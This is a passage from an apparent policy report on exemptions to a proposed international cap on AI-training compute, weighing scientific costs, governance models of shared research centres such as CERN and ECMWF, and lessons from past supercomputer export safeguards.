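If the cap counted only AI chips, researchers could also avoid it by using general-purpose processors. Klocke and colleagues found that a 10 km version of ICON needed 4.4 times as much power to produce results in the same time on such processors. The MIRI draft would prevent this by counting every supercomputer.

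### Many small runs

The cap hinders a project much less when the work consists of small, independent runs. Klocke and colleagues estimate that a version of ICON with a 40 km grid could make good use of about ten GH200 chips and simulate around 3,192 days per day of computing. It would fit within a cap of sixteen chips and finish a 30-year run in 3.4 days.

Suppose a group wants a hundred such runs, each from slightly different starting weather. An exempt machine with 1,000 chips could do them all at once, in 3.4 days. A hundred ten-chip clusters would be equally fast, and ten of those clusters would take 34 days. The exemption saves the group from finding and coordinating many machines, but the results are the same.

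Under the MIRI draft, the small clusters would have to be in different places, because chips in the same building count as one cluster.

### How much science exceeds a cap

The American leadership computing centres, which run very large machines for outside researchers, publish some figures on job sizes. A job is one run of a program. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of computing time that went to jobs on at least a fifth of Frontier, the largest machine at Oak Ridge. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *ALCF CY 2024 Operational Assessment Report* has similar figures for Polaris, a smaller machine. Both machines are made up of units called nodes, each with four main chips. The table converts the job sizes to H100-equivalents by half-precision speed.

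| Machine and year | Jobs counted | Smallest such job, in H100-equivalents | Share of computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, 2023 | A fifth of the nodes or more | About 3,000 | 79% |
| Frontier, 2024 | A fifth of the nodes or more | About 3,000 | 58% |
| Polaris, 2024 | 99 nodes or more | About 125 | 55% |
| Polaris, 2024 | 297 nodes or more | About 375 | 12% |

A cap of sixteen H100s would have stopped at least 55 per cent of the computing on Polaris, and probably much more, since many jobs on fewer than 99 nodes would also have exceeded it. A cap of 1,000, measured by speed, would have stopped none, because all of Polaris equals about 700 H100s. On Frontier, the same cap would have stopped at least 58 per cent of the work in 2024. A cap of 10,000 would have affected only jobs that used more than about two-thirds of Frontier.

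These shares partly reflect the centres' own policies. Oak Ridge gives large jobs priority in the queue, and in 2024 it aimed for jobs on at least a fifth of Frontier to use 35 per cent of the time. On Summit, Oak Ridge's older machine, the share of such jobs fell from 57 per cent in 2023 to 37 per cent in 2024, when there was no longer a target. The projects had also changed, so the removal of the target may not explain the fall. Still, some researchers who use 2,000 nodes could presumably use 200 and wait longer.

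The share of projects that need an exemption is probably much smaller than the share of computing time that needs one. In 2024, seventeen projects received time on the Polaris supercomputer through INCITE, an American competition for the most demanding research. Together with a few projects finishing from the year before, they used 63 per cent of the machine's computing time and 70 per cent of the time used by jobs of 99 nodes or more.

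Few jobs at an ordinary academic centre are large. According to the Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Owens cluster history by the numbers*, 96.6 per cent of the cluster's 36 million jobs used a single node or less. One researcher may submit thousands of jobs, so the share of projects that stayed within one node could be different. The figure still suggests that most day-to-day scientific computing would fit under even a low cap, if the cap applied to jobs instead of whole machines.

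European figures show how much computing time projects receive but not how many chips they use at once. According to EuroHPC JU's *Five years EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025), 2,334 projects received more than 145 million node-hours over five years, an average of about 62,000 each. The 30-year ICON run on 20,480 chips would take 9.2 million node-hours, roughly 150 times the average, though the comparison is inexact because nodes differ between machines.

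Szabolcs Borsányi, a physicist who studies how matter behaves in extreme conditions, received one of the extreme-scale awards. It was for 1,715,200 node-hours over two years on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC User Days 2025 Awards* (2025). That is enough to run 98 nodes continuously for the full two years. The same number of node-hours would also cover 980 nodes for a tenth of the time, or many small calculations run side by side.

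Better figures may soon be possible. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *ALCF Public Data* (2026) includes records of jobs on Aurora, its newest large machine, from January to mid-July 2026. Anyone could use these records to count the jobs and computing time above a proposed cap, but nobody appears to have published a count.

### What the licence would cost

Researchers already spend months getting time on large machines. For EuroHPC's regular awards, work starts up to four months after the application deadline, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU's Regular Access call open for European researchers*. The 2026 deadlines were 30 March and 4 September, so a researcher who had an idea in early April might have waited nine months to begin. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open* also lists only two 2026 deadlines for the largest awards, in April and October.

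American programmes take about as long. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility accepted INCITE proposals for 2026 until 16 June 2025, more than six months before the awards began. Projects in a special programme for Summit started sooner, about three months after applications closed.

Applying also takes work. Applicants for EuroHPC's larger awards need to test how well their programs run on many chips, and it offers a separate grant of up to three months for these tests. Scientific and technical experts then review the proposals, and many fail. Oak Ridge funded 108 of 169 proposals for the Summit programme. When Finland held its own call for extreme-scale projects on LUMI, researchers asked for three times the available time on its graphics chips, according to LUMI.

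Failed applications increase the average amount of work behind each award. If a proposal takes four weeks to write and succeeds as often as those for Summit did, researchers spend about six weeks writing proposals for each award. The four weeks are an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured how long these applications take.

Researchers who win an award of computing time still have to wait for their jobs to run. In the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *OLCF 2024 User Survey Report*, users rated the time to get jobs scheduled lowest of all aspects of Frontier, although 78 per cent were satisfied with it. At the smaller Ohio Supercomputer Center, 91 per cent of jobs started within half an hour, according to the centre's *By the Numbers*. A shared exempt centre that ran jobs from many countries could easily have longer queues than Frontier, depending on its size and how it allocated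 time.

Remote work is hardest when the results are too large to transfer quickly. One complete saved state of the 1.25 km ICON model takes up about 17.5 terabytes, which would take about four hours to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. If a group saved one state for each simulated month of a 30-year run, sending them all home would take about 58 days. It would be better to analyse the results at the centre, which would need extra computers for this.

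A national exemption would also let researchers stay on machines they already know, instead of having to adapt their programs to the centre's machine. In the most demanding part of ICON's atmosphere model, fewer than half of the 2,728 lines of code describe the calculation, and most of the rest tune it to particular kinds of hardware. When Klocke and colleagues moved the model from a small test machine to Alps, they had to work closely with the operators of Alps to adjust the settings.

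Inspectors might ask to see the code to check what the machine is doing. Climate researchers would lose little by sharing it, because ICON's developers already publish theirs, but a company would have more to lose. Abraham and colleagues describe aerodynamic simulations that Whisper Aero, an aircraft firm, ran on Summit to design an electric drone, and its competitors would probably like to see them. Martin (2025), in *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update*, lists proprietary projects among those that can get time at Argonne. EuroHPC has a separate track for industry, even for its largest awards.

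Secret work could hardly move to a shared centre. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, mainly serves the American nuclear weapons programme. The United States would not run that work where foreign staff could see it, so it would have to seek a national licence, keep the work under the cap or refuse to join the agreement.

Researchers who use large machines already face many of these burdens, so only the extra delay and effort count against the licence. Under a cap of 10,000 chips, permission to use 20,480 would save 30 days on each 30-year ICON run. If the licence added four months to the project, the group would need about four such runs, one after another, to recover the time. Under a cap of 1,000 chips, the group might accept a much longer delay, because the 1.25 km model would not run at all without the licence.

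No one has measured how long a licence would take, because none exists. The table compares the three choices using the nearest available figures.

| Cost to the researcher | Staying under the cap | National licence | Shared international centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year ICON run at 1.25 km | 105 days if the cap is 10,000; impossible if it is 1,000 or 16 | 75 days, if the country has a machine like JUPITER | 75 days on a machine like JUPITER |
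| A hundred runs at 40 km | 3.4 days on a hundred small clusters, 34 on ten | 3.4 days on 1,000 chips | 3.4 days on 1,000 chips |
| Wait before work starts | No licence needed | Three to more than six months in recent Oak Ridge programmes; extra wait for a licence unknown | Up to nine months in EuroHPC's regular programme; extra wait for a licence unknown |
| Queue for each job | Usually under half an hour at the Ohio centre | Frontier's lowest-rated aspect, though most users are satisfied | No measurement |
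| Moving data and adapting code | Little | Little for groups already using the machine | Substantial for large projects; no measurement of staff time |
| Disclosure of code | None if the cluster is below the monitoring line | To a national regulator, and perhaps to foreign inspectors | To the centre, and perhaps to foreign inspectors |
| Commercial work | Unaffected | Possible | Possible if members allow it, with less secrecy |
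| Secret government work | Unaffected | Possible if inspectors accept limits on what they see | Impractical |

A national licence would do little for researchers whose country has no large machine. A Portuguese climate group, for example, could not do the 1.25 km run at home even with a licence, but it could apply to a shared centre. For an American group that already uses Frontier, a shared centre would probably mean longer waits and a new machine to learn, with no gain in speed unless the machine was larger than Frontier. The countries with the most computing power would therefore have the least scientific reason to prefer shared centres, so if they supported them, it would have to be for security reasons.

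## How shared scientific centres are owned, hosted and allocated

Governments have shared large scientific instruments since the 1950s, and the treaties behind them deal with most of the questions that an exempt computing centre would raise. Its members would have to settle who owns the machine, who controls the doors and the administrators' passwords, and how to divide the computing time. They would also have to agree with the host state on what its police may do on the site.

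CERN, the European weather centre and EuroHPC differ in how they are owned and hosted and in how they allocate access. SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan, is much smaller, but some of its members are openly hostile to one another.

### CERN

European governments founded CERN to build particle accelerators that few of them could have afforded alone. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits CERN to pure and fundamental research and says that it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". CERN must also publish its results or make them generally available, so all members have access to them.

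CERN is a legal person and owns its accelerators. Each member state pays according to its average national income over three years. The council can limit any state's share and reduce the bill for countries with low income per head. It adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority, and each state has one vote regardless of how much it pays.

A director-general runs the laboratory with staff who may not take instructions from any government. The convention gives no member a fixed share of the experiments. Physicists form international teams and propose experiments, and committees of scientists advise on which to accept. Researchers from the United States and China take part, although neither country is a member.

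CERN has two host states, Switzerland and France. Its headquarters are on the Swiss side of the border near Geneva, and the 27-kilometre tunnel of its largest accelerator runs under both countries. Each host has its own agreement with CERN, and neither may send officials onto the site without the director-general's consent.

Russia was never a member of CERN, a laboratory with no military role, but its physicists worked there under a co-operation agreement. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status and later decided not to renew the agreement, which expired 33 months after the invasion, on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their places in the experiments. CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow whose leading member is Russia.

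### The weather centre in Bologna

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces global forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. Its convention came into force in 1975, according to the *Convention and Protocol*. The centre has 23 member states, including Britain, Turkey and Serbia. ECMWF's *Resoconto annuale 2025* also lists twelve co-operating states, including Israel and Morocco.

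ECMWF's headquarters are in Reading, England, and its supercomputer was there too until the site ran out of room to expand. The members held an international tender for a new data centre and chose Bologna in June 2017. *ECMWF's new data centre in Italy*, by Dell'Acqua, Thomas and colleagues, describes how the region of Emilia-Romagna provided the land, the design and a former tobacco factory. The present machine has four parts, each with 1,920 main nodes, according to Stotles' *ECMWF/ITT/2025/380 Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility*. Each node has two general-purpose processors with 64 cores each, for a total of about 983,000 cores.

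ECMWF is a legal person, buys its own equipment and controls access to it. The *Amended Convention Establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2005) puts everyone who works at the centre under the director-general's authority, forbids staff to accept instructions from governments, and reserves no post for any nationality. The engineers who maintain the Bologna building also work under a contract with ECMWF, which sought a new contractor for the job in 2025, according to Stotles' *ECMWF/ITT/2025/388 Provision of maintenance services for the infrastructure at ECMWF Data Centre*.

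Most of the machine's time can go to the centre's own forecasts and research. At least a quarter goes to the member states, free of charge, under ECMWF's *Guidelines on Distribution of Computer Resources* (2025). Up to a tenth of that share is for "special projects", which the council normally approves one by one. The members split 35 per cent of the rest equally and 65 per cent in proportion to what each state pays.

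Suppose that special projects use their full allowance, which leaves 22.5 per cent of the machine to divide. A state that pays a fraction *c* of the contributions then receives this share of the whole machine:

0.225 × (0.35/23 + 0.65*c*)

A state paying 20 per cent of the contributions to ECMWF gets about 3.3 per cent of the machine, and one paying 0.2 per cent gets about 0.37 per cent, so the larger contributor pays a hundred times as much for about nine times the computing. Members should spread their use evenly over the year, and when demand is very heavy, ECMWF can limit a state to twice its monthly allowance. ECMWF may use any time the members leave idle.

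The voting rules also balance large and small contributors. Each state has one vote, but decisions on the budget, the work programme and expensive equipment need the support of two-thirds of the members, and those members must together provide two-thirds of the contributions. Admitting or expelling a member requires unanimous consent. A state facing expulsion cannot vote on it, but any other member could block the expulsion.

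The only membership to have ended is Yugoslavia's, which the council closed in 2001, years after the country broke up. This is little evidence of whether the members would expel a functioning state.

The United States and China are not members of ECMWF, but both countries' weather services have co-operation agreements with it, the American one until 2035 and the Chinese one until 2029. The convention allows such agreements to give computing capacity only to public agencies of member states, so neither country can use the centre's computer under them.

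### EuroHPC

EuroHPC is a European Union body based in Luxembourg. It can own property and go to court in its own name, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569*. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) establishes it until the end of 2033 and limits the Union's contribution to half of its budget commitments. Participating countries and private members provide the rest, and each country can veto the use of its own money for applicants on its territory.

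EuroHPC owns its largest machines but doesn't run them. It contracts with a "hosting entity", usually a national computing centre, which provides the building, employs the operators and holds the passwords. Sweden's national supercomputing organisation will operate one new machine at Linköping University, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). EuroHPC may hand a machine over to its host after some years.

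ECMWF and EuroHPC have different hosting arrangements in the same Bologna technology district. ECMWF's data centre is the premises of an international organisation and is staffed by that organisation. Nearby, the Italian consortium CINECA hosts and operates a EuroHPC site, the subject of a second announcement by EuroHPC JU (2026). CINECA's managers answer to Italian institutions, and its staff work under Italian law. European law gives some protection to the property of EU bodies, but a EuroHPC machine in a national building is much easier for the host government to reach than one on ECMWF's premises.

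EuroHPC receives a share of each large machine's computing time in proportion to the EU's contribution, up to half, and the hosting countries divide the rest according to what they paid. According to IT-Online, EuroHPC and the hosting consortium are each paying half of the €387.8 million contract for LUMI-AI, a machine due in Finland in 2027. Researchers in any participating country can compete for EuroHPC's share through peer review, while each hosting country sets its own procedure for allocating the national share. Companies can buy some of the time for commercial work.

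EuroHPC's founding regulation directs its machines mainly towards civil applications, a weaker restriction than CERN's ban on military work. The restriction became less clear in January 2026, when the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) amended EuroHPC's mission to include systems that meet "security-use needs". The phrase could cover protection against floods or cyber-attacks, but a defence ministry might read it more broadly.

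The same amendment gives EuroHPC a role in AI gigafactories and sets rules on who may control them. The entity that hosts a gigafactory must be in an EU member state, and its co-ordinator must be under European control. A company controlled from outside the EU would need an agreement between EuroHPC and its home country before it could join a gigafactory's consortium or use its computers. These rules are meant to strengthen Europe's position against competitors. An exempt centre would need nearly the opposite rules, because the states it most needs to reassure are rivals.

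### SESAME

SESAME is a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays for studying materials and living cells. Its founders set it up with UNESCO's support and modelled its governance on CERN's. Jordan provided the site, near Amman, and Germany donated parts of an older machine. When it opened in 2017, the members were Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey.

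Iran and Pakistan do not recognise Israel, and Turkey does not recognise Cyprus, yet delegates from all five sit on SESAME's council. In 2010 assassins in Tehran killed two Iranian physicists who had taken part in SESAME's work. Iran blamed Israel, but both countries stayed in the project.

SESAME had more trouble with money than with diplomacy. Several members were slow to pay, and international sanctions obstructed Iran's contributions. The European Union and other outsiders covered part of the cost. SESAME suggests that hostile governments can jointly run a laboratory for years as long as none of them fears what the others might do with it, and they have little to fear from an X-ray source.

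### What would carry over to computing

| Question | CERN | ECMWF | EuroHPC | SESAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machine? | CERN | ECMWF, which buys its own equipment | EuroHPC, for the largest machines | SESAME |
| Who holds the keys? | International staff | International staff | A national computing centre | The laboratory's own staff |
| Who gets time? | Teams whose experiments CERN accepts | Mostly ECMWF; members by formula | About half by Europe-wide competition, half for the hosting countries | Teams that pass scientific review |
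| May the host enter? | With consent | With consent | National law applies to the building | Under its agreement with SESAME |

CERN is the best-known model for a shared scientific centre, but probably the least informative about breakout. Its members pooled money for an instrument that gives no state a military advantage. Its convention could ban military work without providing for inspectors because nobody can turn an accelerator into a weapon by loading different software. A supercomputer, however, can switch from modelling ocean currents to training a language model in minutes. CERN does show that states will pay for a shared machine for seventy years, which is useful evidence about funding an exempt centre but not about securing it.

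CERN's duty to publish, which stops any member from gaining a private advantage, would also need changing for exempt centres. If a centre trained a protein model that could help someone design a toxin, publishing the model would make that help available to anyone. The centre would have to publish simulation results and papers but decide separately whether to release trained models.

EuroHPC has the most relevant hardware and the largest community of users, but national operators run its machines on national campuses. A government that wanted to use one for forbidden work would be dealing with its own citizens in its own building. If negotiators exempted EuroHPC's sites without changing this arrangement, they would in practice be granting several national licences under a European name.

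ECMWF comes closest in function, because its members share a supercomputer that none of them owns and that ECMWF's staff control. It still differs in two large ways. First, it has one main task, which makes unusual work easier to notice, whereas an exempt centre might serve hundreds of unrelated projects. Second, its members are mostly allies or close partners. The machine is also changing. *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility (HPCF)*, from lrvalstybe.lt, describes a plan to install new clusters in Bologna in 2027 and to add resources built specifically for training machine-learning models.

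### Immunity and inspectors

Unlike an ordinary building in Italy, ECMWF's data centre there has legal immunity. ECMWF's *Amended Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2004) makes the centre's premises inviolable and protects its property from requisition, confiscation and expropriation. Authorities of the headquarters state may enter only with the director-general's consent, which they may assume in a fire. Under an agreement published by ECMWF (2024), the German government accepted a similar rule for the branch in Bonn, where officials need the explicit consent of the head of the office.

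The rules that bar the host country's police from a shared centre can also bar inspectors. Italy could sign the MIRI draft and still be unable to open the Bologna machine to inspection, because its own officials may not enter without permission. Foreign inspectors would also have to ask the director-general, who could refuse or take a week to reply.

Other parts of the protocol cause similar problems. The centre's archives are inviolable, and these would probably include the records of which programs ran on which chips. Goods that the centre strictly needs are free from all prohibitions and restrictions on import and export. This spares a weather service delays at customs, but if the centre is exempt from the compute cap, chips might move without the required notice, which would leave the chip register incomplete.

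The founders could close these gaps by writing the inspectors into the convention. It would name the inspectorate and give it a standing right to enter, read the job records and examine deliveries, which the director-general could not refuse. ECMWF already accepts similar checks on its finances. Independent auditors examine its accounts, on the spot if necessary, and the director-general must give them the help they need. A 2010 agreement between CERN, France and Switzerland lets the two countries' radiation-safety authorities check CERN's installations. An organisation can therefore keep its immunity and still be inspected, as long as its members settle the inspectors' rights in advance.

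To avoid delay, ECMWF's protocol also waives the centre's immunity in a court case automatically if someone requests the waiver and the centre doesn't object within fifteen days. An exempt centre could likewise treat silence as consent to any request that its convention had not foreseen, with a limit of a few hours.

Security clauses create the opposite danger. The protocol preserves each member's right to take "all precautionary measures necessary" for its security, and CERN's convention lets a member withhold information on security grounds. A host could use such wording to justify sending its own officers into the building or refusing visas to foreign inspectors. Arbitration would be too slow to prevent this. At ECMWF's tribunal, the two sides have up to two months to name their arbitrators, who then have another two months to choose a chairman. A forbidden training run on 10,000 H100-equivalents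 would take little more than a day, so the convention would have to require the centre to stop the machine during any dispute over access.

### Terms for an exempt centre

Nobody appears to have drafted terms for an exempt computing centre with both the United States and China as members. The sketch below is inferred from these four organisations, and its numbers are illustrative.

The United States and China would both need to join at the start. Otherwise, either might treat the centre as part of its rival's computing reserve, and under the MIRI draft either could veto the exemption. Other states should have a right to join if they keep the compute agreement and accept inspection. CERN and ECMWF admit members only by unanimous consent, and under that rule either power could exclude the other's partners. A country that had accepted the cap but was denied access to the exempt machine would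 have good reason to leave the agreement.

Contributions based on national income would create a problem that the European centres have largely avoided. At market exchange rates, the United States produces about 26 per cent of the world's output and China about 17 per cent. Under ECMWF's convention, the centre dissolves by default if withdrawals raise the other members' contributions by a fifth. When a state paying a fraction *s* leaves and the budget stays the same, the others' payments rise by *s*/(1 − *s*):

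United States: 0.26/0.74 ≈ 35 per cent

China: 0.17/0.83 ≈ 20 per cent

The departure of either power could close the centre even if every country in the world belonged. Capping any state's share at 15 per cent, which CERN's convention would permit, would limit the resulting rise in other members' contributions to about 18 per cent. But with the cap in place, the members other than the two powers would pay 70 per cent of the budget instead of 57, even if neither power left. Wealthy middle-sized countries would have to pay most of that increase, because charging it to poor ones would defeat the purpose of sharing.

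The ceiling on each state's contribution would also affect voting. Under ECMWF's double majority, states that pay more than a third of the contributions can block a budget or a large purchase. The United States and China could do so together with 43 per cent, but not if each were limited to 15 per cent. They would probably accept losing this power over the choice of scientific projects, but not over changes to the machine's size or permitted uses. Those changes could require the approval of two-thirds of the members and the separate consent of both countries. Stopping suspicious work should be much easier than approving new work, so the inspectorate should be able to suspend a project without a vote.

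The site should not be in the United States or China, and preferably not in a country that depends on either for its defence. Few such countries also have cheap electricity, fast networks and experience with large computers. Switzerland is one candidate, since it already hosts CERN and the Alps supercomputer. ECMWF's choice of Bologna shows that members can choose a site by competition and keep the headquarters elsewhere, but they would have to put security before money when judging bids. Having two host countries, as CERN does, would be harder, because a tightly coupled simulation needs its chips together, although six independent climate simulations could run in six countries.

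Dividing machine time equally would not be enough to give poorer states equal access. If 190 states split 35 per cent of the time on a 20,000-chip machine equally, following the ECMWF formula, each would get the whole machine for about 16 hours a year. The 30-year ICON simulation at 1.25 km, which takes 75 days on a machine of about that size, would use up the shares of more than a hundred countries. States would mostly use such small allowances for work that could run below the cap anyway.

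A shared centre would do better to award most of its computing time by peer review and reserve a fixed portion for projects led from poorer countries. Peer review alone tends to favour groups that already have large computers, because applicants must show that their programs run well on thousands of chips. The centre would need to give the teams on reserved projects time to test their code and lend them programmers to adapt it. Use should be free, as it is for ECMWF's members.

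Expelling a member state should require a two-thirds vote of the members, as at CERN. The accused state should have no vote, and its allies should have no veto. The centre could suspend that state's users as soon as inspectors reported a serious breach, since closing their accounts takes minutes. EuroHPC can transfer an old computer to its host, but under a compute cap such a transfer would give one state an unlicensed cluster, so the centre would have to dismantle retired machines and account for every chip.

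Expelling the host state is harder, because the machine stays on its territory. ECMWF's convention requires a departing or expelled member to compensate the centre for property lost on that member's territory. For a machine like LUMI-AI, this would be around €390 million, which most governments could afford if keeping the computer were a high enough priority.

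## Checking what an exempt machine is used for

A convention can give inspectors the right to enter an exempt centre, but they still have to work out what the computer is doing. American officials have dealt with a similar problem since the 1980s, when they began to license exports of supercomputers to countries that might use them to design nuclear weapons or missiles. Several of the buyers were weather services and universities with a real need for the machines, but the officials still had to find out whether anyone was also using them for weapons.

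### Thresholds for a licence

In 1984, the United States and Japan agreed on safeguards for supercomputers they sold to other countries. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, considers the system effective until the mid-to-late 1980s. Early supercomputers were large, manufacturers made few of them, and buyers needed the manufacturer's help for years, so a government could hardly obtain one in secret or run it alone.

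Cheaper chips made control harder, and the American government repeatedly raised the performance threshold for its export rules. In the early 1990s, safeguards applied to exports above 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The Clinton administration raised the definition of a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993. From January 1996, civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, could receive machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. Military buyers there needed a licence from 2,000 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (1998) by the congressional auditor GAO. In December 2003 the general threshold rose from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The government then adopted a new measure of performance, set out in the Federal Register's *Implementation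 of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

The thresholds rose almost a thousandfold in little more than a decade, and each rise freed some machines from inspection. The government approved 395 export licences for these computers in the 1995 fiscal year and only 42 in 1997. A compute cap would face the same pressure to rise as chips got cheaper and more people owned powerful machines. But better algorithms would give the agreement's members a reason to lower the cap while owners were asking them to raise it.

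### The security safeguard plan

Before a licence for a Tier 3 country took effect, the buyer had to sign a security safeguard plan. The *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, shows what buyers promised. In the sample, an imaginary company in Atlantis wants a 16-processor server for "underwater weather forecasting".

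The customer agrees to use the computer only for activities that the bureau has approved, and never for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them. The customer needs American permission to move or upgrade the machine, or to let anyone run programs on it remotely. The computer must keep a record of every user's activity. The customer's security staff approve each user, inspect programs and logs as necessary, delete any program that breaks the conditions, and keep the logs for at least two years. American officials may visit at short notice, analyse any program that has run on the machine, and check the logs and the list of users.

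All licence applications for Tier 3 countries needed a security safeguard plan, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, though most commercial buyers only had to certify that they would comply. The bureau estimated that about 90 per cent of licences for these countries carried the standard version. Officials could add conditions for riskier buyers. The U.S. House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999), from an inquiry into Chinese purchases of American technology, reports that up to 36 conditions were available, including daily inspection of the logs and a quarterly audit by an independent consultant. American regulations still required a plan in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes them.

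Most of these conditions would suit an exempt scientific centre with few changes. Their main weakness is that the buyer's own employees do the daily checking. If a government decided to misuse the computer, it could also give orders to the people who read the logs. A shared centre could avoid this by having international staff do the checking, as ECMWF has them administer its machine.

### India's weather computer

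India wanted a supercomputer to predict the monsoon. American officials worried that India would use the machine for weapons or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. After a year of deadlock, the two governments reached a tentative agreement in December 1986. Its terms were secret, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* describes a common belief that the United States had dropped its demands for American operators and surprise inspections, which India had objected to as infringements of its sovereignty.

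The US and Indian governments signed an agreement on the sale in October 1987, along with guidelines for later exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. An Indian minister told the upper house of parliament that the United States would release the Cray XMP-14 but not the larger XMP-24, which used identical processors (Rajya Sabha, 1987). India's weather centre, NCMRWF, dates the machine's official opening to 25 March 1989.

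The final conditions were probably stricter than the 1986 reports suggested. Martin and Raghuram write in *Fray over Cray* that the computer remained under direct American security until 1994. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that the centre had turned away Indian defence scientists who wanted to do "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray's managers cited the episode as proof that safeguards worked, as Auerbach (1993) recounts in the Washington Post report *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*.

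The episode is good evidence that the centre controlled who could use the machine. It is weaker evidence that the centre controlled what approved users did with it, because the scientists announced their purpose and asked for access. It would have been much harder to stop a meteorologist who already had an account from running a missile program.

A second sale failed. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American agencies argued for two years about how to prevent its misuse, and India withdrew in December 1992. Meanwhile, Indian engineers had built their own supercomputer, the Param, by linking as many as 256 small, readily available computers. It cost about $350,000, and India could use it for nuclear research without asking anyone. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against such exports, thought the policy had succeeded because India had to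 build its own machine. Others pointed out that the United States had lost both the sale and any say in how India used its computer. GAO later found that American officials had rated the Param at about 2,000 MTOPS without testing it, because India refused them access.

An undeclared Param would violate a compute cap, so India could not have chosen it openly. The dispute still suggests that the conditions of a licence affect whether governments want one. If inspection at an exempt centre is slow or humiliating, some governments will be more tempted to build a hidden machine, which inspectors would have to find before they could check its use.

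### China's job logs

The United States set unusually thorough conditions on the sale of IBM supercomputers to the China Meteorological Administration. An American citizen had to check how the agency used them, and the job went to Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM employee who was already in Beijing adapting weather programs to the machines. He described the work to The Next Platform, a news site about large computers.

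Each time a program ran, the computer recorded details such as the program's name and running time. Every three months Christidis sorted these records by user and by program, calculated statistics and sent a report to IBM's Washington office, which passed it to the government. American diplomats and defence officials sometimes visited to ask what he thought. He says he had access to all the logs and never saw anything remotely suspicious.

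This is one man's recollection, and he worked for the company that hoped to sell the next machine. The logs also recorded whatever file names users chose, and as Christidis observed, nobody would call a file "NUCLEAR_EXPLOSION.exe". His main advantage was probably his other job, because someone who has spent months tuning a weather program knows how many processors it needs and how long it should take. Such a person is more likely than a visiting diplomat to notice a forecast that takes three days to run.

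His clean record could also mean either that the checks deterred misuse or that China never intended to put secret work on a foreign machine that a foreigner was watching. The Next Platform favours the second explanation, since China could run classified calculations on computers from its own manufacturers. Even then, a compute cap would benefit somewhat, because the inspected machine would be useless for cheating, but the search for undeclared machines would become more important.

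### Visits that did not take place

Most exported machines had nobody like Christidis. The main check was the post-shipment verification, in which American officials visited the buyer after delivery. According to GAO, embassy staff made 20 such visits for computers worldwide over three years in the mid-1990s, and teams from Washington made another 19 in 1997. Britain, Germany and France did not admit American inspectors, but made the checks themselves and sent the results to Washington.

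China had refused visits since the early 1980s, citing sovereignty. In June 1998 it agreed to them, on conditions that the U.S. House Select Committee thought made the agreement useless. China treated American requests as non-binding, and its own ministry would do the checking. American diplomats could attend only by invitation, and no check could take place more than six months after a computer arrived. An American official described slightly better terms, with the American commercial attaché present when the ministry carried out checks. By mid-November, the two sides had completed one check, and another was pending. The committee estimated that China might have received as many as 603 American high-performance computers since 1996.

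One Chinese case shows how basic checks on a buyer can expose a false statement. In 1997 a Sun Microsystems computer went to a "Changsha Science and Technology Institute" for what the Hong Kong reseller described as education and research. An American enforcement official asked the embassy in Beijing about the institute. China's trade ministry eventually replied that the institute did not exist and that the real buyer was a company with reported ties to a defence commission. Sun got the machine back in November, eight months after delivery. A visit that only confirmed the computer was in a building in Changsha might have found nothing wrong.

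### What GAO found in 1998

GAO concluded that a post-shipment visit could confirm that a computer was in the right place but not how it was being used. The visiting officials had no special computer training. Experts at the American nuclear weapons laboratories told GAO that a user could easily conceal a machine's purpose. Specialists could discover that purpose by examining the computer's internal data, but this would be expensive and intrusive.

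The safeguard plans contained many of the necessary powers, but the government hardly used them. Commerce officials said they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did. They had not made short-notice visits or monitored any machines remotely. They considered it the exporter's job to make sure buyers followed the plans, but the exporter had little reason to look hard for violations by its own customer.

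In a companion report, also entitled *Export Controls* (1998), GAO found that, except for nuclear weapons, government officials had not worked out how particular countries would use the computers for military purposes or how much performance they would need. Inspectors of an exempt centre would have a clearer idea of what to look for, because the MIRI draft forbids training an AI above a specific number of operations.

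### The Israeli sales

In November 1994 the United States approved the sale of a Cray supercomputer to a network of Israeli universities, some of which had links to nuclear and missile research. Cray said that its staff could enter at any time and that the American government would learn of any suspiciously large calculation. An official who had opposed the sale called the safeguards a "fig leaf", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. He argued that too many people could log on and that skilled scientists could defeat the checks. Israel was allowed to design aircraft on the machine, and even an expert would struggle to tell the air-flow calculations for an aircraft from those for a missile, or at least to be sure enough to make a diplomatic protest.

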